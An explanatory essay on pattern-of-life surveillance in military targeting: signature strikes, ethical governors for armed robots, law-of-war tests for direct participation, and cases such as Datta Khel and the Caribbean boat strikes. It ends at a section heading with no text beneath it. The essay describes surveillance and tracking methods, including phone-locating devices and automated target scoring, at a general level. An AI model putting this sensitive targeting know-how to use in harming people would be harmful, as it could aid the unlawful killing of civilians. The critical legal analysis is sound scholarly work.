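# Pattern-of-life analysis and the use of past behaviour in automated targeting decisions

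## What pattern-of-life analysis and ethical governors are

Pattern-of-life analysis uses repeated observation to work out the routines of a person, group or place, in order to predict behaviour or notice when it is unusual. Most people do a little of this without trying. Someone who has lived opposite the same family for a year knows that the father leaves for work at twenty to eight, the grandmother visits on Sundays and the kitchen light goes off around eleven. They can predict that the house will be empty on Tuesday at ten, and they will find a light at three in the morning odd, though a passer-by would not.

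In pattern-of-life analysis, armed forces and intelligence agencies study people's routines using cameras on aircraft, intercepted phone signals, informants and, lately, other people's security cameras. They use what they learn to decide whom to attack, and where and when. Some researchers have proposed that software should check each attack by an armed robot before the weapon fires. One such design, the ethical governor, tests the proposed attack against coded rules. Combining the two is awkward because the check happens at one moment, while the reasons for the attack may date from weeks earlier.

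### Three military uses

The simplest use of pattern-of-life analysis is to find someone whose name is already on a list. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who led al-Qaeda, was hiding in a house in Kabul and liked to read alone on its balcony soon after dawn, according to a New York Times report summarised in IndraStra's *"Pattern-of-Life Intelligence" Used by CIA to Hunt Zawahiri* (2022). This habit gave the CIA its opportunity to kill him by letting it predict where he would be, but it was not part of the case against him.

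The routine may belong to people around the target. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. Israeli intelligence had broken into Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and found one that showed where members of Ali Khamenei's security team parked their cars. From the footage it built files on the guards' addresses, their work schedules and the officials they protected, and it used algorithms to sort the data. An Israeli intelligence official compared the result to knowing the street you grew up on, where "you notice a single thing that's out of place". The sources are anonymous and had reason to advertise their skill, though Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* notes that two more unnamed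 sources told the Associated Press that hacked cameras helped to plan the attack. By Berman's account, the CIA also had a human source, and the timing of the strike depended on learning that Khamenei planned to be at his compound that Saturday morning.

A second use of pattern-of-life analysis is to judge whether unidentified people are fighters by watching how they behave. Each criterion the observers apply is called a signature. The American government did not publish its signatures, but the news organisation ProPublica collected examples that officials, most of them anonymous, had given to reporters about Pakistan. They included men assembling a car bomb in a compound, armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, and "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, described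 the criteria much more bluntly as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40".

These examples require quite different amounts of information about past behaviour. A camera can record men building a car bomb in a single scene. To establish that someone has travelled out of an al-Qaeda compound, observers must first have learned what the compound is and then kept sight of the traveller. To say that a man associates with known militants, an observer needs a history of both him and his companions. Munter's version requires only a guess from the air at a person's age and sex, with no history.

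Software now does part of this work. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is an interactive story by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. Its characters are fictional, but according to Airwars the technology is in use in places that include Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In the story, a program analyses one man's calls, online contacts and movements, including three recent trips near an enemy base, and rates him seven out of ten. At seven, the system classes him as a member of the opposing army. An analyst then has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating.

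Routines also show when other people are nearby. Two weeks of surveillance may show that the children in a house leave at half past seven and come home at one, which a single image cannot. Zawahiri's mornings on the balcony were also useful because he read there alone. When the United States loosened its rules for strikes in Pakistan in 2008, it required that the risk to civilians be low. A commander can hardly judge that risk without knowing something about who usually comes and goes. Press reports of the rule did not explain how commanders were to judge it.

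### Personality strikes and signature strikes

A personality strike is an attack on a named, identified person. A signature strike is an attack on people whose names are unknown but whose behaviour matches criteria thought to identify fighters. In the law journal article *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, Heller (2013) described the targets of signature strikes as men with "defining characteristics associated with terrorist activity" and wrote that the vast majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes. In a lecture at UCLA, he gave the 2011 killing of the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen as an example of a personality strike.

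The two kinds of strike differ in what the attacker knows beforehand, regardless of who turns out to have died. IRE's *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010) summarises a Los Angeles Times report that in some cases the CIA discovered only after an attack that it had killed a suspect it had been looking for. These were still signature strikes because the CIA did not know the target's identity when it attacked.

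In practice the evidence for the two kinds overlaps. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, describes how American special forces in Afghanistan hunted men on a list mainly by tracking mobile phones and mapping social networks from the calls. The list held names, but the forces followed phones and inferred from behaviour who was carrying them. Behaviour can also help to put a name on the list. Lawfare's *Kill-Lists and Network Analysis* explains that officials look for the people whose deaths would most damage the enemy organisation, and it treats both network analysis and pattern-of-life surveillance as tools for choosing them.

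Not every signature strike follows long observation. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* includes several days of observation in its definition, while Geographical Imaginations says only that a sustained pattern of life frequently triggers such strikes, as opposed to a sudden response to an imminent threat. The looser description fits the record better, because one of the earliest signatures that officials mentioned was a convoy that looked like Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders on the run, which observers would not have had several days to watch.

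### From Iraq to Pakistan

Police have long staked out suspects' houses. Between 2004 and 2007, American special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan turned the stakeout into a round-the-clock airborne method. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) describes how they did it; ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. All three were serving officers with experience of the campaign, and Michael Flynn was then director of intelligence at US Central Command. They called the insurgent a "low-contrast" enemy. An airfield or a warship stands out from its surroundings, but an insurgent looks like everybody else except when he attacks.

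Their remedy was to stop sharing surveillance aircraft evenly among units and instead mass them over a few places for long periods. They called this the "Unblinking Eye", a day-and-night stakeout from the air to build a pattern of life. In the closing stages of a hunt, they recommended keeping the equivalent of three aircraft over a target at all hours, enough to watch a site continuously and also follow the vehicles that left it. Analysts noted every place and person a target visited and used these visits to map the network, including its meeting houses, sources of money and weapons stores. Each new address gave them another place to watch. After enough hours they could recognise a man by his walk, his clothes, his companions or the way he parked. The air strike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006 followed more than 600 hours of such surveillance.

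Flynn and colleagues were arguing for a larger fleet. They refer to hundreds of successful raids but give no count of the unsuccessful ones, so the article is better evidence of how the method worked than of how often it was right. According to the article, the task force normally preferred capturing people to killing them, because prisoners, documents and phones supplied the next leads. Soldiers who enter a house also find out who was in it, an advantage the article does not dwell on. There is much less chance of finding out when a missile is fired into territory where no troops will follow.

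Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, were territory of that kind. Early in 2008 President George W. Bush's national security advisers relaxed the rules for attacks there, according to a New York Times story carried on 22 February by The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. American forces had previously had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. Under the new rules they could strike a convoy that merely had the characteristics of one carrying such leaders, as long as they judged the risk to civilians to be low. The version in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also suggested that the new rules might have their biggest effect at a secret CIA base inside Pakistan.

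The phrase "pattern of life" entered the reporting two years later, in a May 2010 newspaper story by Cloud. *Rules expand CIA drone use* reported that in 2008 the Bush administration had secretly allowed the CIA to attack suspected militants whose full identities it did not know, based on "pattern of life" analysis, and that President Barack Obama had kept the permission in place. Before the 2008 permission, the agency could in most cases kill only people whose names were on an approved list. Officials said that drones sometimes watched for days to gather the justification for a missile strike, and one described the dead as people whose "actions over time" had made the threat obvious. The officials declined to describe the standard of evidence in any detail.

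The change altered the campaign's scale as well as its targets. By Cloud's account, attacks went from a few dozen a year to several a week. Reuters' *The drone affair* (2010), published the same month, analysed figures from American government sources and found that since the summer of 2008 the CIA had killed about twelve low-level fighters for every middle- or high-ranking leader. An agency is much less likely to know a foot soldier's name than a commander's, though rank alone does not show whether it knew who someone was.

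### The ethical governor

An ethical governor is a software component that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks the action if it breaks one. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed it in the late 2000s for armed robots that select their own targets. He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. The component sits between the part of the robot that proposes to fire and the weapon. It blocks attacks that a rule prohibits, such as those on a hospital or outside the mission area, and attacks that no rule of the mission requires. Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works*, a news item from May 2009, reported that Arkin was in the first stages of development. By then he had built a research prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, which ran in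 a simulator. In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stopped it from firing because a rule protects cultural property.

### Two identical images

The cemetery was in the scene, and so were the soldiers, once the drone's sensors had classified them as soldiers. Many of the judgements that pattern-of-life analysis supports depend instead on past behaviour that the current scene does not show. In two versions of an invented case, a drone's camera takes an identical image of the same man digging beside a road at seven in the morning. In the first version, he has spent the past week clearing the irrigation channel that runs along the road, a few metres each morning. In the second, he has spent the week visiting, at night, a house where men make bombs, and on Tuesday he dug beside a different road, where a truck blew up the next day.

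A check that receives only the image gets the same input in both versions, so a fixed rule must return the same answer in both. Either it allows the attack on a man clearing a ditch, or it blocks the attack on a man burying a bomb. A sharper camera or a cleverer rule would not help, because the two scenes are the same. Even a rule that involves some chance would give both versions the same probability of attack. A check whose answer depends only on the present observation is called memoryless. A cautious designer could still make it safe by having it block the attack every time, and would accept that some bomb-layers will finish their work.

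Real systems, however, seldom receive only a picture. It may come with a label, such as "confirmed bomb-layer", from an analyst or a scoring program that did follow the man through the week. The check can then tell the two versions apart, but only by relying on someone else's reading of the past, which may be mistaken. The man who cleared the ditch could be given the same label because he accepted a lift from the wrong neighbour on Thursday, and a governor that tests its rules against the label would treat him as the bomb-layer. This leaves open whether an ethical governor can make judgements that depend on the past when it evaluates the present situation, and how much of the man's week it would need to store to make them well.

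## What observed behaviour must show before an attack is lawful

Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a man digging beside a road depends on what he is doing and whether he regularly fights for the group that makes the bombs. They may not attack a civilian who is clearing a ditch. They may attack a civilian who is burying a bomb while he does it and on his way home, but not at home the next day. If he regularly fights for the group, they may attack him at any time, even while he is clearing a ditch.

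### Protection that stops and starts

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. The United States has never ratified it. Lawyers nonetheless widely regard its provisions on military targets and precautions as customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The rule on civilians who fight also appears in Additional Protocol II, which covers some wars between a government and an armed group.

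Under article 51(3), civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who fires a mortar on Monday night loses his protection that night. He has it again on Tuesday, when he is back in his field, although the police may still arrest him and a court may jail him. Lawyers call this the revolving door. An analyst who sees him on Tuesday cannot treat the record of Monday's attack as sufficient reason to kill him.

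The same point has come up in Israel, where the defence minister has promised to kill everyone who led Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. According to press reports discussed in Just Security, the Israeli army's international law division took the position that lethal force under the law of war is "preventive". On that view, a man's part in the attack may be evidence that he still fights for Hamas, but it does not in itself justify killing him.

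Under Article 50(1), an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt. The Pentagon denied in its 2015 Law of War Manual that customary law contained a general presumption of this kind. It revised the passage in 2023, and the manual now directs commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise.

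Under article 52(2), an object such as a building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The test applies at the time of the attack, so a barracks that has become a clinic no longer counts as a barracks, even if it is still listed as one. The Minab school had once been part of a naval base, and the American target file still described it that way.

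Article 57 obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not, so their duty to check continues after the decision to attack. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A drone crew that has watched a house for two weeks can check far more than a platoon under fire, and would have more trouble explaining a mistake.

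### Who counts as a fighter

Applying the revolving door to a guerrilla army would oddly protect its full-time fighters from attack while they slept, even though soldiers on the other side could lawfully be killed in their beds. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, spent five years discussing the problem with groups of 40 to 50 legal experts. One of its legal advisers, Melzer (2009), wrote the resulting *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance is not binding and expresses only the Red Cross's views, since the experts disagreed on several points.

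Melzer set three conditions for calling an act direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. It must also be meant to help one side in the conflict at the expense of another. Preparing for a specific attack and travelling to and from it also count. The return ends once the person has put down or hidden their weapon and gone on to something else.

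Members of an armed group cease to be civilians, and an enemy may lawfully attack them at any time, for as long as they have what Melzer calls a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight may have such a role before he fires a shot. The group's recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers do not have one unless they also fight.

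Such armed groups seldom keep public rosters, so an attacker may have to infer a person's fighting role from "conclusive behaviour". Melzer's example is someone who has repeatedly taken part in fighting for a group, in circumstances suggesting a lasting role rather than a temporary one. A fighter can also give up the role without declaring it, by leaving the group for good and returning to civilian life, or by permanently taking up work that involves no fighting.

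Repeated fighting is not enough by itself, however. Melzer also holds that a civilian who has fought several times, willingly or under pressure, regains his protection after each occasion, because nobody can reliably predict from his record what he will do next. Two men with identical records of attacks could therefore differ in legal status because only one belongs to the group, and video of every attack might not show which one.

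The American test for membership is broader. Officials regard anyone who is formally or functionally part of an enemy armed group as a lawful target, even if their job is not fighting. The Law of War Manual lists possible signs of membership, including using the group's facilities, travelling along its secret routes and accompanying its members in remote places. The argument for this test is that an army's cooks and clerks are lawful targets, so an armed group's should be too.

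The argument against it is that an armed group has no uniform or payroll to show who belongs. People may feed fighters or drive them around because they are related to them, are paid, or are afraid to refuse. Melzer rejected "abstract affiliation" and family ties as criteria because they invite error and abuse. Heller observed that the United States had announced no limit on how long such people remain targets, and inferred that it did not restrict membership to those with a continuous combat function.

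The two approaches also differ over someone who may have left an armed group. Under the Red Cross guidance, doubt about whether a man still fights counts in his favour. Under the American manual, a former member is no longer a target, but there should be concrete signs that he has returned to peaceful life. The first rule helps a man who quietly stopped fighting two years ago and whom nobody has watched since, while the second leaves him in some danger. His file is a stale record, a classification that was once right but that no one has checked since the facts changed.

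### Five judgements that one image cannot settle

Put together, these rules leave an attacker with at least five judgements that depend on something earlier than the current image.

1. Lasting role in an armed group. A photograph of a man with a rifle shows that he has a rifle, which according to Heller is true of nearly all men in Yemen. To conclude that fighting is his regular role, an observer needs to know what he has done before, for whom, and whether he has since stopped.

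2. Current participation. A civilian without such a role is a lawful target only during a particular hostile act, including the preparation and the journeys. Melzer illustrates the limits with aircraft. Loading bombs onto a plane for an attack is direct participation, even if the attack is a day away. Taking the same bombs from a factory to a store, for some unspecified later use, is not.

3. Surrender or injury. A fighter who surrenders, or whose wounds put him out of the fight, regains protection as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Raised hands are visible in a single frame. A man lying on the ground may be wounded, asleep or taking cover, and an observer who saw him fall a minute ago is far better placed to tell.

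4. Civilian presence. Planners must estimate the civilian harm an attack would cause, and people indoors are invisible from above, so the estimate rests on earlier comings and goings.

5. Present use of a building. Past use can mislead here, because a building may have changed hands or purpose. Ten months of watching a house used by fighters are worth little if they ended last spring and a family has moved in.

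The history needed ranges from a minute to establish an injury to months to establish a role in a group. It must also be recent, which matters most for buildings. Missing history leaves doubt, and article 50(1) requires a person to be treated as a civilian when his status is in doubt. A check that received only the current image and applied this rule would block most attacks on people out of uniform.

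### Fourteen signatures

In his 2013 article, Heller checked the signatures that officials had described to reporters against these rules. He asked whether a signature, if true, would make the person a lawful target, and then whether the attacker had enough evidence that it was true. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes. He sorted fourteen reported signatures by the first question, as follows.

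| Heller's verdict | Reported signatures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; an al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp | The person is taking part in hostilities, or the weapons or site are themselves a lawful target |
| Uncertain | Armed men travelling towards the fighting; operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; "facilitating" terrorism; a rest area | Depends on the purpose of the journey, the training, the help or the building |
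| Inadequate | Men of military age in an area of terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in territory al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such territory | Fits civilians as well as fighters |

Further observation can strengthen or weaken the case for an attack. Armed men on the road towards Afghanistan are lawful targets if there is evidence that they are going there to carry out an attack. A trainee who has gone home from a camp may be only a reservist, and Heller thought that to attack him lawfully the United States would need evidence that he had fought before or was training for a specific operation. According to UCLA's report of Heller's lecture, people who facilitate terrorism participate directly in hostilities if they guide fighters or bring them ammunition during a battle, but not if they feed them, lodge them or raise money. A house where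 fighters occasionally spend the night remains a civilian house.

Longer observation does not make an inadequate signature sufficient grounds for attack. Even if an analyst proves that a man is 25 and has tea every week with a Taliban commander, those facts do not make him a lawful target. A civilian does not lose protection from attack by sympathising with an armed group or associating with its members.

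Even the adequate signatures are open to some dispute. Heller argued that weapons and the truck carrying them are military objectives, so the driver's death may be lawful incidental harm. By Melzer's standard, transporting weapons is direct participation only when it forms part of a specific operation. An attacker may destroy the truck on either view. But if the driver is still a civilian, the attacker must weigh his death against the military gain, and may not target him once he has parked and walked away. The Red Cross's experts were also divided over people who build bombs for an armed group, though they generally agreed that workers in a munitions factory are not direct participants.

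Heller was more sceptical about the evidence. International law has no agreed standard of certainty for attacking unknown people, and the government did not publish its evidence. He argued that observers must track someone over time, using intercepted communications and human sources, to confirm that he belongs to an armed group. Yet most of the dead were low- or middle-level militants, who are seldom put under such expensive surveillance, and the most disputed strikes took place in areas where informants and intercepts were scarce.

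Heller concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the law of war, while others violate it or need evidence that the United States is unlikely to have. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he predicted that progressives and conservatives would both find much to dislike. His analysis is limited because he was working from short phrases given to newspapers. The criteria actually used may have been stricter than "consorting with known militants" or just as loose, and outsiders could not find out.

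### Behaviour without a name

The common objection to signature strikes, that the attacker does not know who he is killing, is weak as a point of law. *I Might Need You To Kill* (2013), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that behaviour has always been the basis for telling combatants from civilians. Soldiers in ordinary wars hardly ever know the names of the people they shoot at. Pejic, writing as a senior legal adviser at the Red Cross in *Extraterritorial targeting by means of armed drones*, agrees that the law does not require an attacker to know a target's identity, and thinks the term "signature strike" only causes confusion. The attacker needs sufficient evidence that the person has a continuous combat function or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

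*What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* takes the opposite view and doubts that commanders can have done "everything feasible" to verify a target whose precise identity they do not know. This is too broad as a general rule, since a man firing a mortar is a lawful target whatever his name. But the doubt is fair in the harder case, where the man is doing nothing hostile when the missile arrives and the lawfulness of the strike depends entirely on his past behaviour.

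A name is useful in the harder case because it connects the man on the screen to existing records: an old arrest, an informant's report, or news that he left the group last year. Without a name, observers have only what they have gathered since they began watching him. CNAS accepts that it is difficult to tell whether somebody is even involved in supporting a hostile group without several types of intelligence collected over an extended period, and that even then the law may not permit an attack on him. So the reply about names is right, but an attacker who lacks a name must still prove the same thing with less evidence.

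### The meeting at Datta Khel

On 17 March 2011, American drones fired missiles into an open-air gathering at Datta Khel, in the Pakistani tribal district of North Waziristan, and killed about forty people. American officials told reporters anonymously that the dead were a large group of heavily armed men, some linked to al-Qaeda, and that all had behaved in a way consistent with militants.

Pakistani officials and survivors said the gathering at Datta Khel was a jirga, a traditional council of elders, that had met to resolve a quarrel over a chromite mine. Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, publicly condemned the attack on what he called a meeting of peaceful citizens. Survivors told researchers from law clinics at Stanford and New York University that the elders had notified the local army post ten days in advance. They said four men from a local Taliban group also attended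 because no settlement would hold without them. Associated Press reporters who later interviewed villagers about ten drone strikes counted 38 civilians and tribal police among the dead at Datta Khel.

The two accounts agree on much of what a camera would have seen. A large group of men had gathered, some probably armed, as men in the area commonly are, and a few belonged to the Taliban. ProPublica lists "large groups of armed men" among the signatures that an intelligence official gave the Associated Press a year later. Everyone present was also consorting with known militants that morning. Heller classed that signature as inadequate, and Datta Khel illustrates why.

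Knowing how a jirga sits, who had called this one, and why the Taliban were invited could have helped observers tell the council from a war party. Weeks spent following militants would not necessarily have given them that knowledge. Even if they had recognised the jirga, the presence of four fighters would not have been enough to justify the strike, because they would still have had to weigh the deaths of some three dozen other people against the value of killing those four. American officials never published the intelligence behind the strike, so it is unclear whether the observers missed the signs of a jirga or saw them and interpreted them differently.

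### From near certainty to the boat strikes

In May 2013 President Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. They required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be killed or injured. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that the administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. In 2013 the White House denied that it treated every such man near a target as a combatant.

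These were policies, stricter in places than the law of war, and a later president could withdraw them. They also had exceptions, and CNAS noted at the time that signature strikes would apparently continue in Pakistan. In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda target killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, along with Ahmed Farouq, an al-Qaeda leader. According to *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, the government had not been entirely certain whom it was attacking. It was right that al-Qaeda was there but did not know that the hostages were there too.

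President Donald Trump replaced the rules in 2017. His version dropped the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans and lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty". It kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the general rule, but officials in the next administration found that plans for particular countries often required only reasonable certainty for civilian men. In October 2022 President Joe Biden restored near certainty for both the target's presence and the safety of civilians. He also required the president's approval before officials added anyone to the list of people whom American forces could target outside war zones. Early in 2025, after Trump returned to office, CBS News reported that his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had loosened the limits again and given commanders more freedom to choose targets.

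On 2 September 2025 the United States began attacking small boats in the Caribbean that it said were smuggling drugs, and it later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific. The administration says it is in an "armed conflict" with "narco-terrorists", but NPR's *What to know about U.S. military strikes on alleged drug boats* reported in June 2026 that the administration had offered little evidence about the people it was killing. The strikes closely resemble signature strikes, and supporters have used that comparison to defend them, according to The Daily Beast.

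In briefings to Congress in late October 2025, officials acknowledged that they did not know who they were killing and could not meet the burden of proof to prosecute survivors (The Intercept, 2025). Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said officials had told her they did not need to "positively identify" those on board. By her account, given in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*, they needed only to show a connection to one of the gangs, even one "as much as three hops away". That could mean a boatman whose employer buys from somebody who knows a gang member.

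The phrase Jacobs reported is ambiguous. If the officials meant that they did not need names, they were repeating CNAS and Pejic's point, which is sound. But in military usage, positive identification means the required degree of certainty that a proposed target is a lawful military target, whether or not the person's name is known. If the officials meant that, they were saying that they did not need such certainty about each person aboard. The three hops suggest the second, more worrying reading, because a connection of that kind falls well short of membership even under the broad American test.

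The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded to such reports by saying that intelligence had confirmed that the people involved were narco-terrorists. But at a briefing in November 2025, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the campaign relied on intelligence linking the vessels to drugs, and that American forces often did not know who was on board, according to CNN's account, relayed by Latin Times. A boat's history can be good evidence about its cargo, but it is much poorer evidence about a deckhand who joined that morning. WOLA, a human rights group that opposes the strikes, argues that the official category of "affiliates" is loose enough to include passengers, migrants and fishermen.

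Even certainty about the cargo would not make an attack lawful. Smuggling cocaine for profit does not meet Melzer's conditions for direct participation, and neither does raising money for an armed group. Organised violence that does not amount to an armed conflict, whether by pirates or gangsters, is a matter for law enforcement, and police may not kill a suspect for what he is carrying. Nor would a valid claim of self-defence against the gangs settle who may be killed. Heller insists that a state's right to use force across a border is separate from whether a particular person is a lawful target. Schmitt (2014), who is more sympathetic to American drone strikes, makes the same distinction in *Drone Law*.

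The first boat carried eleven people, while almost every later strike killed between one and four. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims of Human Trafficking* (2026) pointed to this difference, and a senior official has conceded that some of the dead may have been trafficking victims. The crowd on deck was visible before the attack. It was the sort of departure from routine that pattern-of-life analysis is supposed to catch, since smugglers have little reason to fill a small boat with people instead of cocaine.

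A follow-up attack the same day killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The law of war protects the shipwrecked as it protects the wounded, so their protection depended on whether they were still fighting, if they ever had been. Members of Congress who watched the video in December gave opposite accounts. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, described men trying to right the boat and carry on, while Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two people in distress on a wreck that could not move.

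The strikes continued into the following summer. Responsible Statecraft's *Does the Pentagon even know who its boat strikes are killing?* reported 215 people killed in 63 attacks in less than ten months.

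## How surveillance is turned into a record of behaviour

An analyst needs a record of what happened earlier to decide that a man regularly fights for an armed group, or that a house is empty until one o'clock. Sensors supply only fragments of that record, such as a few minutes of video or a phone's connection to a mast. Analysts and software find the people and vehicles in these fragments, link sightings that seem to show the same person, label what the person was doing and compare it with what is normal. They can make mistakes at every step, and they mostly accept the results of earlier steps without checking them.

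A pattern of life is distinct from the record that describes it. *Integrating Activity Predictions in Knowledge Graphs* (Sculley, Stockton and Hare, 2025) defines a pattern of life as the part of a process picked out by the pattern of change in the "realizables" its participants realise. A realizable is a capacity or tendency that shows only in the right circumstances, such as salt's capacity to dissolve in water. A man who could drive to work by several roads has several such capacities. If he takes the same road at half past eight every working day for a year, that regularity is his pattern of life. Groups can also have patterns of life, such as the rounds of a guard patrol.

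Under this definition, the pattern of life is what the man does, whether or not anyone is watching, and the file about him is a description that can be wrong. The three researchers proposed the definition themselves, building it on two standard vocabularies for organising data. According to *Capabilities* (2024), American defence and intelligence agencies had adopted these vocabularies as baseline standards by January 2024.

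### What the sensors collect

Drone video shows a small area in detail. Some operators compare it to "looking through a soda straw", according to The Intercept, which in 2015 published classified documents on American drone strikes. Wide-area cameras photograph a whole town at once, typically at a frame or two each second, but a person may be only a few pixels across. Phone records cover huge numbers of people and may go back years, but the locations they give are sometimes accurate only to the neighbourhood around a mast. Street cameras cover the places the city chose to watch when it installed them. An informant can report a conversation held indoors, but may be repeating a rumour or acting on a grudge.

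The record therefore shows only what these sources can detect, and the gaps are uneven. Suppose a man calls at twenty houses in a week, including his mother's, several customers' and one where fighters meet. If the only drone is watching the fighters' house, all of his recorded visits are to fighters. Each entry is true, but together they give a badly misleading picture of whom he visits. Following him when he leaves would help, and the American task force in Iraq did follow vehicles away from the sites it watched. But analysts would still know far more about people who had called at a suspicious address than about their neighbours.

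### Finding people and vehicles

Armed forces collect much more imagery than people can examine. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

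Software now often examines the imagery first, drawing a box around each person or vehicle it finds and attaching a label, such as "truck". It can miss things, find things that are not there, or attach the wrong label. In the fictional attack described by Airwars, software classes four people loading trucks as men of military age from their size and the way they walk, and identifies their loads as large boxes or crates. Airwars warns that such programs perform poorly in some settings and lighting.

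People make mistakes at this work too. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in a demonstration reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). But a tired analyst who overlooks a shovel one day may well notice it the next, while a program that mistakes a long-handled shovel for a rifle will probably do so every morning. After ten days, the file would contain ten sightings of a man with a rifle, and the added observations would make the error look more certain.

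### Joining sightings into a track

A track is a series of sightings over time that are treated as the same person, vehicle or phone. An entry such as "visited the bomb-makers on Monday, dug beside the road on Tuesday" is useful only if the same man did both. Tracks break when someone walks under trees, enters a crowded market or gets into one of several similar cars. They also break when a drone has to leave and no other aircraft can take over, which operators call a "blink". Blinks were a major challenge, according to documents The Intercept published. American drones also had to fly farther to reach their areas in Yemen and Somalia than in Iraq or Afghanistan, which left less time for surveillance on each flight.

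When somebody reappears after a break in surveillance, an analyst or a program has to decide whether it is the same person. If they cannot tell, the track ends and the gap is visible in the record. If they choose the wrong person, the record continues with no sign of the error. For example, if a man who spends his mornings clearing an irrigation channel walks through a market at the same time as a bomb-layer, the bomb-layer's history could be attached to him.

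Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose each handover from one sighting to the next keeps the right identity 98% of the time, and errors are independent. After two handovers, the chance that the track is still on the right person is about 96% (0.98 × 0.98). It falls below one half at the thirty-fifth handover, and after fifty it is about 36% (0.98^50). For a track to have a 95% chance of still being on the right person after fifty handovers, each one would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

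The 98% is invented for illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent because they cluster in difficult places. Suppose half of all tracks cross open country, where 99.9% of handovers are correct, and half go through busy towns, where 96.1% are. The average is still 98%, but after fifty handovers about 95% of the country tracks are intact and only about 14% of the town tracks. An analyst who knows only the average will trust the town tracks too much.

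Analysts can also restart the count of handovers. If a man goes home to the same house every night and someone recognises him at the door, the handovers before that moment no longer matter for knowing who he is now. With a reliable check after every ten handovers, the chance of a swap since the last check never rises above about 18%. The check does not correct earlier entries, however. If his track was swapped with someone else's on Monday afternoon and he was recognised on Monday night, an analyst must still delete the afternoon's entries.

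### A phone is not its owner

A phone identifies itself whenever it connects to the network, so software following it is much less likely to confuse it with the phone beside it. The Intercept reported that most American drone strikes were aimed at phones. A drone could carry a device, code-named GILGAMESH, that imitated a mobile phone mast, forced the target's phone to connect, and used the phone's signals to locate it.

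However, the device locates the SIM card, not its owner. He may have lent the phone to his brother, sold it or left it at home, and some families share one. Operators called it a "touchdown" when they had knocked out the target's phone and a "jackpot" when they had killed the person they intended to kill.

The link between a phone and a name is often even weaker. In Airwars' story, the system uses the phone company's registration data to match a SIM card to a thirty-year-old man called Christo, but the person who registered the SIM may not be the one carrying the phone. Video can help, since an analyst who repeatedly sees a man stop walking just as the phone stops moving has fair evidence that he has it. Comparing the two sources can correct errors in either, because video doesn't show a person's name and phone records don't show who is carrying the phone. Someone still has to make the comparison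 shortly before an attack, because a phone can change hands quickly.

### Labelling activities and places

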